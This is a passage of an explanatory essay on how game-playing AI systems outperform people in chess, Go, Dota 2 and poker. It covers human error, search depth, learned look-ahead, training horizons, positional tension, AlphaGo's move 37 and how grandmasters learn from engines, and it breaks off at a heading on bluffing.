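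Sunde and colleagues studied 215,000 moves by professionals and found that in slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of playing the engine's choice, after controlling for the time remaining and the complexity of the position. This is probably because players think longest when they are unsure. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that elite players blundered least often on their fastest moves, but that those blunders tended to lose more than a pawn's worth of advantage.

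Chess players often run short of time in difficult positions, so it is hard to tell how many of their blunders the clock causes. Dziwniel and Lu estimated this using a model trained to imitate human moves, including mistakes. In positions where players were nearly out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model on 11.4%. When the researchers gave the model the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. If the model imitates people accurately, time pressure caused about a fifth of those blunders.

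Poor indoor air quality may also lead people to make more mistakes. Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023), in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, put sensors in a German church hall during three chess tournaments held between 2017 and 2019. They used Stockfish to evaluate about 30,000 moves by 121 players, mostly amateurs, and compared each player's moves on evenings with cleaner and dirtier air. Players could not choose the air quality or their opponents. An extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised the rate of meaningful errors by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 8%. Between moves 31 and 40, when players had to hurry to meet a time limit, the increase was 3.2 points.

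Twenty-one evenings are thin evidence for such a large effect, because everyone in the hall breathed the same air and each evening counts as little more than one observation. Künn and colleagues found the same pattern in games from Germany's top league, using outdoor pollution readings from 2003 to 2019. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but its exact size remains doubtful.

Age also affects accuracy. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, found that move quality rises and then falls over a player's life. Move quality climbs steeply until the early twenties, peaks at about 35 and declines after 45, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit our cognitive peak* (2020). Players who get worse may give up professional chess, which would make the true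 decline steeper than the one measured from their games.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. In the Go games that Cerioli and colleagues examined, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves but erred on nearly 15% of moves late in the game. Fatigue could explain the increase, but so could harder positions or time pressure. In the church hall, errors peaked at move 40, where the time limit fell. If tiredness were the main cause, errors should have kept rising after that.

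A machine doesn't breathe, age or tire. It searches less deeply when it has less time, but it doesn't panic or forget how much time it has left. It still faces difficult positions, and difficulty was by far the best predictor of human error. If a program finds the right move in a hard position more often than a person does, the reason is better search or evaluation, so much of what looks like accuracy is planning and judgement. The separate part is steadiness, which means playing as well on move 80 as on move 10. The Go programs were steady in contested positions, where their error rate stayed low throughout the game.

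### Why steadiness changes the contest

Against another person, waiting for the opponent to make a mistake is a reasonable strategy. If two players each have a 2% chance of a serious error per move, there is a 25% chance over 40 moves that the opponent errs and the player doesn't. A player who merely avoids trouble will therefore win a good number of games. Against a machine with a 0.1% error rate, that chance falls below 2%, while the chance that only the human errs is 53%. Fan Hui drew a similar contrast between human mistakes and AlphaGo's stability.

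Steadiness also makes small leads more valuable. In the professional Go games, both sides kept making mistakes that let the other catch up, and every game was still undecided after 35 moves. The programs' games were decided much earlier, because a lead of 1.5 to 2 points was often enough to win. A person who falls slightly behind such an opponent can't count on getting another chance.

So the human has to create winning chances, usually by complicating the position, which helps only if the complications are harder for the machine than for the person. Anderson and colleagues found that a more dangerous position multiplied the error rate by roughly the same factor at every rating. If that held for machines too, a position four times as dangerous would raise the human's chance of an error on each move from 2% to 8% and the machine's from 0.1% to 0.4%. Over 40 such moves, the chance that the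 machine errs and the human doesn't would fall from just under 2% to about 0.5%.

### Accuracy alone does not win

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who never errs will never lose, but can win only when the opponent makes a mistake. Mistakes were common in the church hall, and fewer than a fifth of games there ended in a draw. Draws would be much more common against a careful opponent.

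A machine that never erred and punished every serious error, but did nothing to provoke one, would win 55% of 40-move games against a person who errs on 2% of moves, and draw the rest. Its score of 78% corresponds to an Elo lead of about 215 points, well short of dominance. To score the 97% implied by the rating gap between the best programs and Carlsen, it would need the person to err in 94% of games, or on nearly 7% of moves, and perfect defence alone would not raise the person's error rate. By Anderson and colleagues' fitted curve, which covers only endgames, top players err on 2% of moves when about two thirds of the legal moves are blunders, and on 7% when nearly nine tenths are. To win that often, the machine has to keep steering its opponent into positions where nearly nine tenths of the legal moves are blunders.

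Accurate players can win more easily in Go. The second player usually receives compensation that includes half a point, which prevents draws. A player can therefore win by keeping a small lead, but still has to gain that lead first.

In a drawn position, the tablebase rates every move that keeps the draw as equally correct, even if one leads to a trivial ending and another leaves the opponent with a single safe reply. Choosing the second move, which Anderson and colleagues call speculative play, makes a win more likely but is no more accurate.

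## Planning: looking further ahead

A player who wants to steer an opponent into positions where most moves are blunders has to plan far enough ahead to foresee them. In this section, a move is one player's turn (a ply in chess), so four moves ahead means two turns for each side.

### How search grows, and how programs cut it

If each player has *b* legal moves per turn, looking *d* moves ahead means examining *b*^*d* lines. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the main paper on OpenAI Five, puts *b* at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. In chess, looking two moves ahead means examining about 1,200 lines, and six moves about 1.8 billion. If Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, had checked lines at the same rate, six moves would have taken it nine seconds, eight moves three hours, and ten moves 160 days. In Go,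 six moves would have taken two weeks.

Alpha-beta pruning cuts this number without changing the answer. Suppose a program has found that one move keeps the game level. It tries a second move and finds that the first reply it checks wins the program's queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip every other reply to it. If the program always tried the best move first, it would need to examine only about 2*b*^(*d*/2) lines. Looking ten moves ahead in chess would then take about 105 million lines, or half a second at Deep Blue's speed. No program orders its moves that well, because it would have to know the best moves before searching. Engines like Stockfish save more time by also cutting short the search of moves that only look bad, at the risk of missing a good one.

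Leela Chess Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the search gives more visits to moves that the policy rates as more probable or that lead to positions with better evaluations. The engine then plays the most visited move. This lets it follow a few promising lines much further than the rest, but a strong move with a low initial probability may get very few visits. That would explain why Leela missed the forced checkmate in the puzzle mentioned earlier.

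### What more thinking time buys

Even with perfect alpha-beta ordering, each extra move of depth in chess multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35), so doubling the thinking time adds only about 0.4 of a move. If every extra move adds the same number of Elo points, every doubling of time also adds a fixed number, and going from one minute to two helps as much as going from one hour to two.

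Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, cite older experiments with the engine Houdini in which Elo rose roughly linearly with search depth, up to 20 moves. They caution that there is no fixed conversion, because the gain depends on the engine, its evaluation, the hardware and the time limit. Engines that prune differently also do different amounts of work at a nominal depth of 20.

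The gains from looking further ahead probably shrink among the strongest engines, which already search deeply enough to hold most drawn positions. In Cerioli and colleagues' sample, a player who was at least a pawn ahead after 40 moves went on to win 71% of games between people but only 59% of games between engines. The positions were not matched, but we would expect this difference if engines defend bad positions better than people do.

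### How far ahead people look

No person can examine a billion lines, or even a thousand. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead than novices or just choose better moves to think about. Chess is too complicated to settle the question easily, because a good move could come from deep calculation or from recognizing a familiar pattern.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) therefore used a simpler game. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers built a model that scores positions by simple patterns, such as three pieces with an open fourth square, and searches the most promising lines first. They fitted the model to people's choices to estimate how deeply each person planned. Stronger players planned more moves ahead, both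 in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. Experts also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately.

The researchers inferred depth from a fitted model rather than observing it directly, although the model also predicted response times and eye movements. This depth can't be compared with Stockfish's, since the games differ and Stockfish counts moves differently. Still, the study shows that people and machines both improve partly by looking further ahead. A person needs long practice to look a little further, while an engine needs only more time or a faster computer.

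### Planning without explicit search

A system can also look ahead without running a search. With tree search switched off, Leela's network can choose a move in a single pass through its layers and still play strong chess. It might do so purely by recognising patterns, or it might work out future moves internally. The second possibility is plausible because the policy learns to predict which moves a full tree search would visit most, and some internal look-ahead would help with that.

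Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The network holds a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the numbers for the square where the rook will land should affect whether it plays the knight move.

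The researchers replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at one layer with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the third move's destination had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the 61 other squares, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. This connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could identify the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

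Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, so they did not show that the network uses it in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence for the seventh was weak, which suggests that the network's look-ahead reaches its limit near that point. In puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to track more than one line.

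Cruz also found that the mechanism varies greatly with the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues discovered matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to, as after a sacrifice. This looks more like a set of specialised shortcuts than a general search procedure.

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final choice was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, and a classifier could read the third move up to 79% of the time. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

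The researchers suspected that the late layers favoured safety too much. They adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but no longer solved 129 others. The full engine could also recover the lost moves by searching, though it needed more search than with the policy from the second-to-last layer. So explicit search partly corrects the network's preferences.

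Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network in a position where White's queen can checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, below a pawn capture at 35.8%. Suppressing the internal signal for a white pawn uninvolved in the checkmate raised the mating move's probability to 90.6%, while inserting a false signal that a black rook defended the target square lowered it to 9.3%. The researchers also found that the network's top two moves in a position usually depend on largely separate internal features, which is consistent with it evaluating candidate moves in parallel. But finding a checkmate in one move doesn't require deep calculation, so this case is better evidence of how the network assesses attack and defence than of how far it looks ahead.

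The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from another game, Sokoban, in which a single player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned by trial and error, with no search and no built-in model of what its actions would do. They could read from its internal numbers where it was going to walk and push each box. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when one turned out to be blocked. The agent's plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start.

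The researchers then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short route. When they wrote the long route into its final layer, it took that route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they made random changes of similar size. The figures for box routes were 80.6% and 4.1%. The agent had evidently been following the plans the researchers had read. Neither this study nor those of Leela compares internal planning with a person's, so they show how a machine can plan without search but not how much this helps it beat people.

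### Horizons in real-time games

Tree search is much harder to use in Dota 2, where two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions every 0.133 seconds, and a 45-minute game contains about 20,000 such steps. According to OpenAI, the system used no search, so any long-term planning it did had to come from training.

During training, the system learned to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so a reward *n* steps away has weight γ^*n*. The half-life is the delay at which the weight falls to one half. Setting γ^*n* = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives:

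half-life = ln 0.5 / ln γ steps

With γ = 0.998, the half-life is 346 steps, or 46 seconds. In one training run, OpenAI gradually raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life to 2,310 steps, or about five minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives an even higher γ of 1 − 1/6300.

Berner and colleagues use a different measure, the horizon, which is the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. It equals the total weight of all future steps, expressed in game time, and is about 1.44 times the half-life.

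| Discount factor γ | Half-life | Horizon | Weight of a win 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | practically zero |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 0.25% |
| 1 − 1/6300 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes | 4.2% |

At the lowest value, winning a 45-minute game would have had no noticeable influence on what the system learned to do in the opening minutes. The system would have had to rely on more immediate rewards, such as those for collecting resources and killing opponents. OpenAI kept some of these throughout.

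Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. This is good evidence that learning from distant consequences made the system stronger. It doesn't show that the system looked further ahead than people do, because the opponent was another program.

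A discount factor also shows only how much later rewards count in training, not whether the system foresees them. Raiman and colleagues tested for foresight by training small networks to predict future events from OpenAI Five's internal state. They found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although the system's weights had been adjusted using only 2.1 seconds of play at a time. In OpenAI Five's first game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out.

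The range of 30 to 90 seconds may partly reflect the method. The prediction networks had their own discount factor, with a two-minute horizon, so they were poorly suited to detecting longer plans. They could also predict the enemy's attacks, which OpenAI Five did not plan, so some of what they detected may have been an accurate forecast of the game rather than a plan. Unlike Bush and colleagues in their Sokoban study, the researchers did not edit the internal state to see whether the team would attack somewhere else.

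OpenAI Five did not look especially patient either. Berner and colleagues observed that it spent resources more readily than people and was quicker to use abilities that take a long time to recharge. Human players tended to save both for a better opportunity. OpenAI Five's approach may have been good judgement about when to save, but it doesn't fit the idea that the system won by waiting longer.

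### Tension in chess

In chess, tension means pieces could capture each other but neither side has done so yet. Each unresolved threat makes the position harder to calculate. Cerioli and colleagues measure tension with a network of the pieces and the contested empty squares. They link two pieces if one can capture the other, or if one could recapture after the other was taken. They link a piece to an empty square if it could capture an enemy piece that moved there.

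The tension, λ₁, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these links. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with their length, with the number of *n*-step routes growing roughly as λ₁^*n*. If every link counts as one, two linked pieces have a tension of 1, three pieces in a chain have 1.41, and three pieces each linked to the other two have 2. Tension rises when threats interlock, so that a single capture would affect many other pieces.

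Cerioli and colleagues compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between Stockfish and Leela. Tension peaked higher in the human games but fell faster, while the engines kept positions unresolved for longer. An appendix to the paper, however, describes the middlegame peaks as higher in the engine games. The researchers attribute the human peaks to memorised openings. Once the players had to calculate for themselves, they tended to simplify by exchanging pieces. About 20% of moves in the human games were captures, compared with 13% in the engine games.

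Completely random play produced the most tension, so high tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Among players trying to win, though, total tension over the game rose steadily with human ratings from 1000 to 2700, and less regularly with Stockfish's search depth. People also kept more tension when they had more time. These patterns fit the explanation that people simplify because they can't calculate everything, but the researchers didn't measure memory or mental effort.

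The comparison is between people playing people and engines playing engines. Tension depends on both sides, because either can start an exchange, so the results don't show what an engine does against a person. In simulated games, a larger gap in skill led to lower tension, so an engine might well simplify quickly against a weaker human. The human games were also rapid or blitz, with at most about 25 minutes a player, while the engines had two hours each. Slower human games had slightly more tension but followed a similar curve.

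It is also unclear whether the longer tension wins games. In decisive games of both kinds, one side usually gained an advantage of about a pawn shortly before tension peaked, and the long complicated phase that distinguishes engine games came mostly after that. This phase may still help the engine that is ahead keep its lead or the one that is behind defend.

### The opposite pattern in Go

In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues applied the same idea to groups of stones and contested areas of the board in Go. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point, then added a stone at random and recorded how the estimates changed. Two groups have a strong link if they are close together and the extra stone affects both. Tension is again the largest eigenvalue and is high when one local fight could change several others.

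Here tension fell as players got better. Beginners' games were tenser than random play because beginners fought at close quarters and left many weak groups. By about 10 kyu, a middling amateur rank, tension had dropped below the random level, and it kept falling towards the professional level. KataGo's games also became less tense when the researchers gave it more search. A skill gap raised tension, and games between a version of KataGo with very little search and one with much more were among the tensest.

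Professionals nevertheless became more tolerant of tension over time. Their average tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, and surged after AlphaGo's win in 2016. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to people learning from machines. That is plausible for the surge, since professionals now train with Go programs, but less convincing for the earlier rise, because the best programs in 2008 were still far weaker than professionals. By the latest period, professionals averaged only slightly less tension than Leela Zero, a superhuman Go engine. So tolerance of unresolved positions cannot explain much of the engines' remaining lead in Go, unless the measure misses something important.

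### One ability or several

"Long-horizon planning" could mean depth (how many moves a player works out), patience (how much a player will give up now for a later gain) or tolerance of complexity (how many unresolved threats a player can handle at once). A strong chess engine often combines these, but each can occur without the others. Grandmasters reach very complex positions from memory, without calculating. OpenAI Five learned from consequences many minutes away without searching through future moves. Random play produces a lot of complexity with no planning at all. Another common measure of long-horizon ability, the length of tasks that language-model agents can complete, differs from all three because it also depends on recovering from mistakes.

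Depth, patience and tolerance of complexity are therefore better treated as separate advantages. The evidence that depth helps win games is the strongest, because the same engine plays better when it searches deeper. The Dota 2 experiment with longer horizons gives some support for patience. The evidence for tolerance of complexity is correlational, and the correlations have opposite signs in chess and Go.

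A match could test whether an engine's tolerance of complexity is a real advantage over people. Grandmasters would play the same engine from balanced starting positions, half of them tense and half already simplified. If the engine scored much better from the tense positions, the advantage would be real. If it scored about the same from both, the tension in its games would be mostly a matter of style.

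## Judgement: valuing positions better and finding unfamiliar moves

Looking ten moves ahead helps a program only if it can judge which lines are worth following and which resulting positions are good.

### How a program learns to value a position

People used to write the evaluation by hand. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the 2016 version of Stockfish scored features that experts had chosen, such as the pieces on the board, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results. The total was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first had to play out any pending captures. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that nobody found a set of features that worked for Go, so programs had to learn their evaluation from games.

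AlphaZero learns it from self-play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a policy **p** and a value *v*, a prediction of the result between −1 and 1. The program plays a game against itself, using search to choose the moves. The result *z* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

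The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the policy matches **π**, the share of search visits each move received. The last penalizes large weights.

A single result is a poor guide to a position's value, because a player can lose from a good position. Over many games, the value that minimises the squared error is the average result. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and similar positions lead to 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses, the best value is 0.5. The policy improves at the same time, because search finds better moves than the policy would alone. The policy learns to suggest those moves immediately, and the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of this training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generating the games.

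### How a better estimate replaces search

In a chess fortress, one side has more pieces but no way to break through, and the players can shuffle back and forth until a draw is declared after fifty turns each. A program that mainly counts pieces may need to search all the way to that point to detect the draw. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a network from the team behind Leela and includes such a position. The network finds the only drawing move and rates the position as a draw without searching.

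AlphaZero's matches show how much less a program has to search when it evaluates positions well. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against the 2016 version of Stockfish and 100 games of shogi against Elmo, a champion shogi program, with one minute per move.

| Opponent | AlphaZero's positions per second | Opponent's positions per second | Wins, draws, losses | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
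| Stockfish (chess) | 80,000 | 70 million | 28, 72, 0 | about 100 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 40,000 | 35 million | 90, 2, 8 | about 400 |

Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero but didn't win a game. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching that many more positions would be enough to look almost four moves further ahead.

AlphaZero searched fewer positions, but it ran on four specialised chips and did far more work on each position, so it did not necessarily use less computation. The fixed minute also prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult moves, and the two programs searched in different ways, so AlphaZero's evaluation doesn't fully explain its advantage. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which suggests that good judgement makes search more productive as well as less necessary. Stockfish's developers have since added a learned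 evaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the resulting Stockfish 17 the strongest chess engine.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program can play chess using evaluation alone. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network scores every legal option and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this rating, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

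Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was only 2299, which is 596 points lower than its rating against people. Within a single pool, a gap that large would predict a 97% score for the higher-rated player. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: people resign lost games while programs play on; the two groups rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The 2895 rating is therefore good evidence that the network beats strong people at fast chess, where they also have little time to calculate, but weak evidence about slow games.

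The network also had help from Stockfish. It scored a checkmate in three and a checkmate in five the same, as a 100% chance of winning, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. The training data also contained the results of about 8,864 days of Stockfish's calculations, so much of the search had taken place before the game. The network may also look ahead internally, as Leela's does.

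A tournament between programs gives a better idea of how much search adds. Leela's value network had a rating of 2418 when it was used only to rate the position after each legal move. Adding a search of 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating to 2858 and AlphaZero's from 1992 to 2470. With gains of that size, each program would be expected to score about 93% against its version without search. So judgement alone can beat most people at blitz, but even a small search makes the same program far stronger.

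### Move 37

The most famous example of machine judgement is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally below a white stone on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, where the opponent usually gets territory in return. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls that players learn from a young age to use it only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth line, it seems to give the opponent too much territory.

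Commentators first took the move for an error. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, the professional Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had entered it wrongly. A Wired passage quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) reports that the commentators could not begin to judge the move's merits. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post about the match, says it first looked like a beginner's move that would let White secure the whole right side.

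Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because its policy first learned to imitate people. The low probability counted against the move in AlphaGo's search, which ranks each move by its average value so far plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy's probability for the move and shrinks as the search visits it. With equal visits, a move with a 30% probability gets 3,000 times the bonus of one with a 1-in-10,000 probability. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that move 37 must therefore have had a very high estimated value.

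The stone strengthened Black in the centre and towards the top of the board. Lee defended the top instead of taking the territory on the side, and late in the game AlphaGo pushed him back two rows there. The move also explained earlier ones that had looked odd. At move 15, AlphaGo had threatened to cut two white stones apart, which professionals usually do much later. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, explains that moves 29 and 37 made the early threat work, and AlphaGo ended up with about 10 points of territory in that area.

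Silver says move 37 led to a pattern in the centre that won the game, but other evidence suggests that it mattered less. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's main developer says that stronger programs' evaluations barely change around move 37, that Lee's reply was fine, and that other moves were about equally good. If other moves were about as good, this one can't have decided the game. It could still have been strong, because an accurate evaluation already assumes the best play, so even a brilliant move can't raise it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same move.

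The move was strange by human habits but an ordinary candidate for a network trained by self-play. The developer adds that a recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25% before any search. A policy trained on human games gave it 0.01%.

He also thinks Go programs are furthest ahead of people in this kind of judgement. He says professionals still occasionally outcalculate the best programs in sharp fights, but nobody outplays them by building up small long-term advantages. He is a strong amateur rather than a professional, but he has spent years studying these programs. If he is right, judgement explains more of their lead in Go than calculation does.

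### Why winning moves can look slack

AlphaGo chooses a more likely win over a larger one because its training rewarded it only for winning. Suppose it is ahead and has two options. One is a fight with a 95% chance of winning by 25 points and a 5% chance of losing by 20. The other is a quiet move that gives up some territory, with a 99% chance of winning by 7 and a 1% chance of losing by 5. The fight has the better average margin, about 23 points against 7, but AlphaGo would choose the quiet move. An opponent who is counting territory would see that move as a mistake or a sign that the program has eased off.

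This may be part of what Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, noticed. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he said that AlphaGo played calmly where a human might have started a fight. In a close game, though, a preference for safe wins cannot explain calm play, which would have to come from a judgement that fighting wasn't worthwhile.

Judgement also explains some of AlphaGo's other odd moves. DeepMind describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, where, according to a Go saying, there is "only defeat". The stones gained just 4 points of territory and made White stronger towards the centre. Most players would have rejected the sequence immediately, but AlphaGo accepted it because AlphaGo could limit the value of White's strength. So a move that looks slack may give up a little for safety, or it may be better than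 it looks.

### Can people learn this judgement?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's chess ideas to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the lines its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI system choose better moves. They then collected positions that showed each pattern strongly.

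Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, seeing 36 to 48 puzzles in all. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterward.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn advance, and then brought it back. This seems to waste a turn, but the advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn advance.

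The study is too small to show how much the grandmasters learned. It had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players could have improved by guessing what an unusual player would do. But grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another, which suggests that some understood more than their scores show.

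Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between KataGo's estimated win rates for its own choice and for the human's. If those win rates are 55% and 52%, the move scores 97. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016.

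A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to make the sequence of moves so far unlike any earlier game. After 2016, professionals began to play novel moves sooner and became much better at choosing them. Before then, novel moves had scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, leaving novel moves only 0.09 points worse on average.

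Memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the improvement, which also appeared among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice and in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is new. As in chess, scoring moves with a program similar to those the players train with may still overstate the gain. The best evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from a natural experiment described by Bilalić and colleagues. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

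*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a smaller effect in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. The two findings are compatible because Beheim looked mainly at the first two stones, while Shin and colleagues looked at any new sequence in the first 60 moves. Professionals seem to have kept their main openings and improved how they play from them.

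### Is "creativity" the right word?

Dharna and colleagues use move 37 to argue that AI can create new knowledge rather than only recombine its training data. Silver calls self-play a creative process because the program tries variations, keeps those that work, and builds on them, millions of times over. He gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then abandoned some in favour of its own, which professionals now study. This is stronger evidence than one surprising move because the program had found the human sequences before replacing some of them.

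A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion objects that people never defined their terms. Before the match, they said computers lacked intuition and creativity, and afterwards they applied those words to whatever AlphaGo had done. KataGo's developer sees no difference in kind between move 37 and the surprising moves of top professionals, which most strong amateurs would not consider either. Google put the odds of Lee's move 78 in the fourth game at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

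Move 37 was creative in the sense that it was good and new to experts, but probably not in the sense of deliberately breaking with convention, because AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, not originality. "Good judgement, free of some human habits" is a more exact description. A famous move is also a selective sample of a program's judgement. KataGo's developer says that the networks' first choices are often wrong and would lead to tactical blunders if search did not filter them out. Opponents see only the moves that survive this search, so the program's initial judgement looks more reliable than it is.

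## Hidden information: guessing well and being hard to read

In poker and Stratego, unlike in chess and Go, each player knows something the other doesn't. Playing well therefore also means inferring the opponent's cards or pieces from their actions while revealing little about one's own.

Concealing a hand can mean giving up the best action for it, because that action is often the most revealing one. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm give the example of a player who wants to bet with the best possible hand. If the player bets only with such hands, opponents will learn to fold to every bet, and the best hand will win very little. The value of a bet therefore depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other hands.

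The kind of search that works in chess fails when information is hidden. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Every option then has an average value of zero, so the program may settle on always playing rock, and an opponent who notices will always play paper.

### How often to bluff

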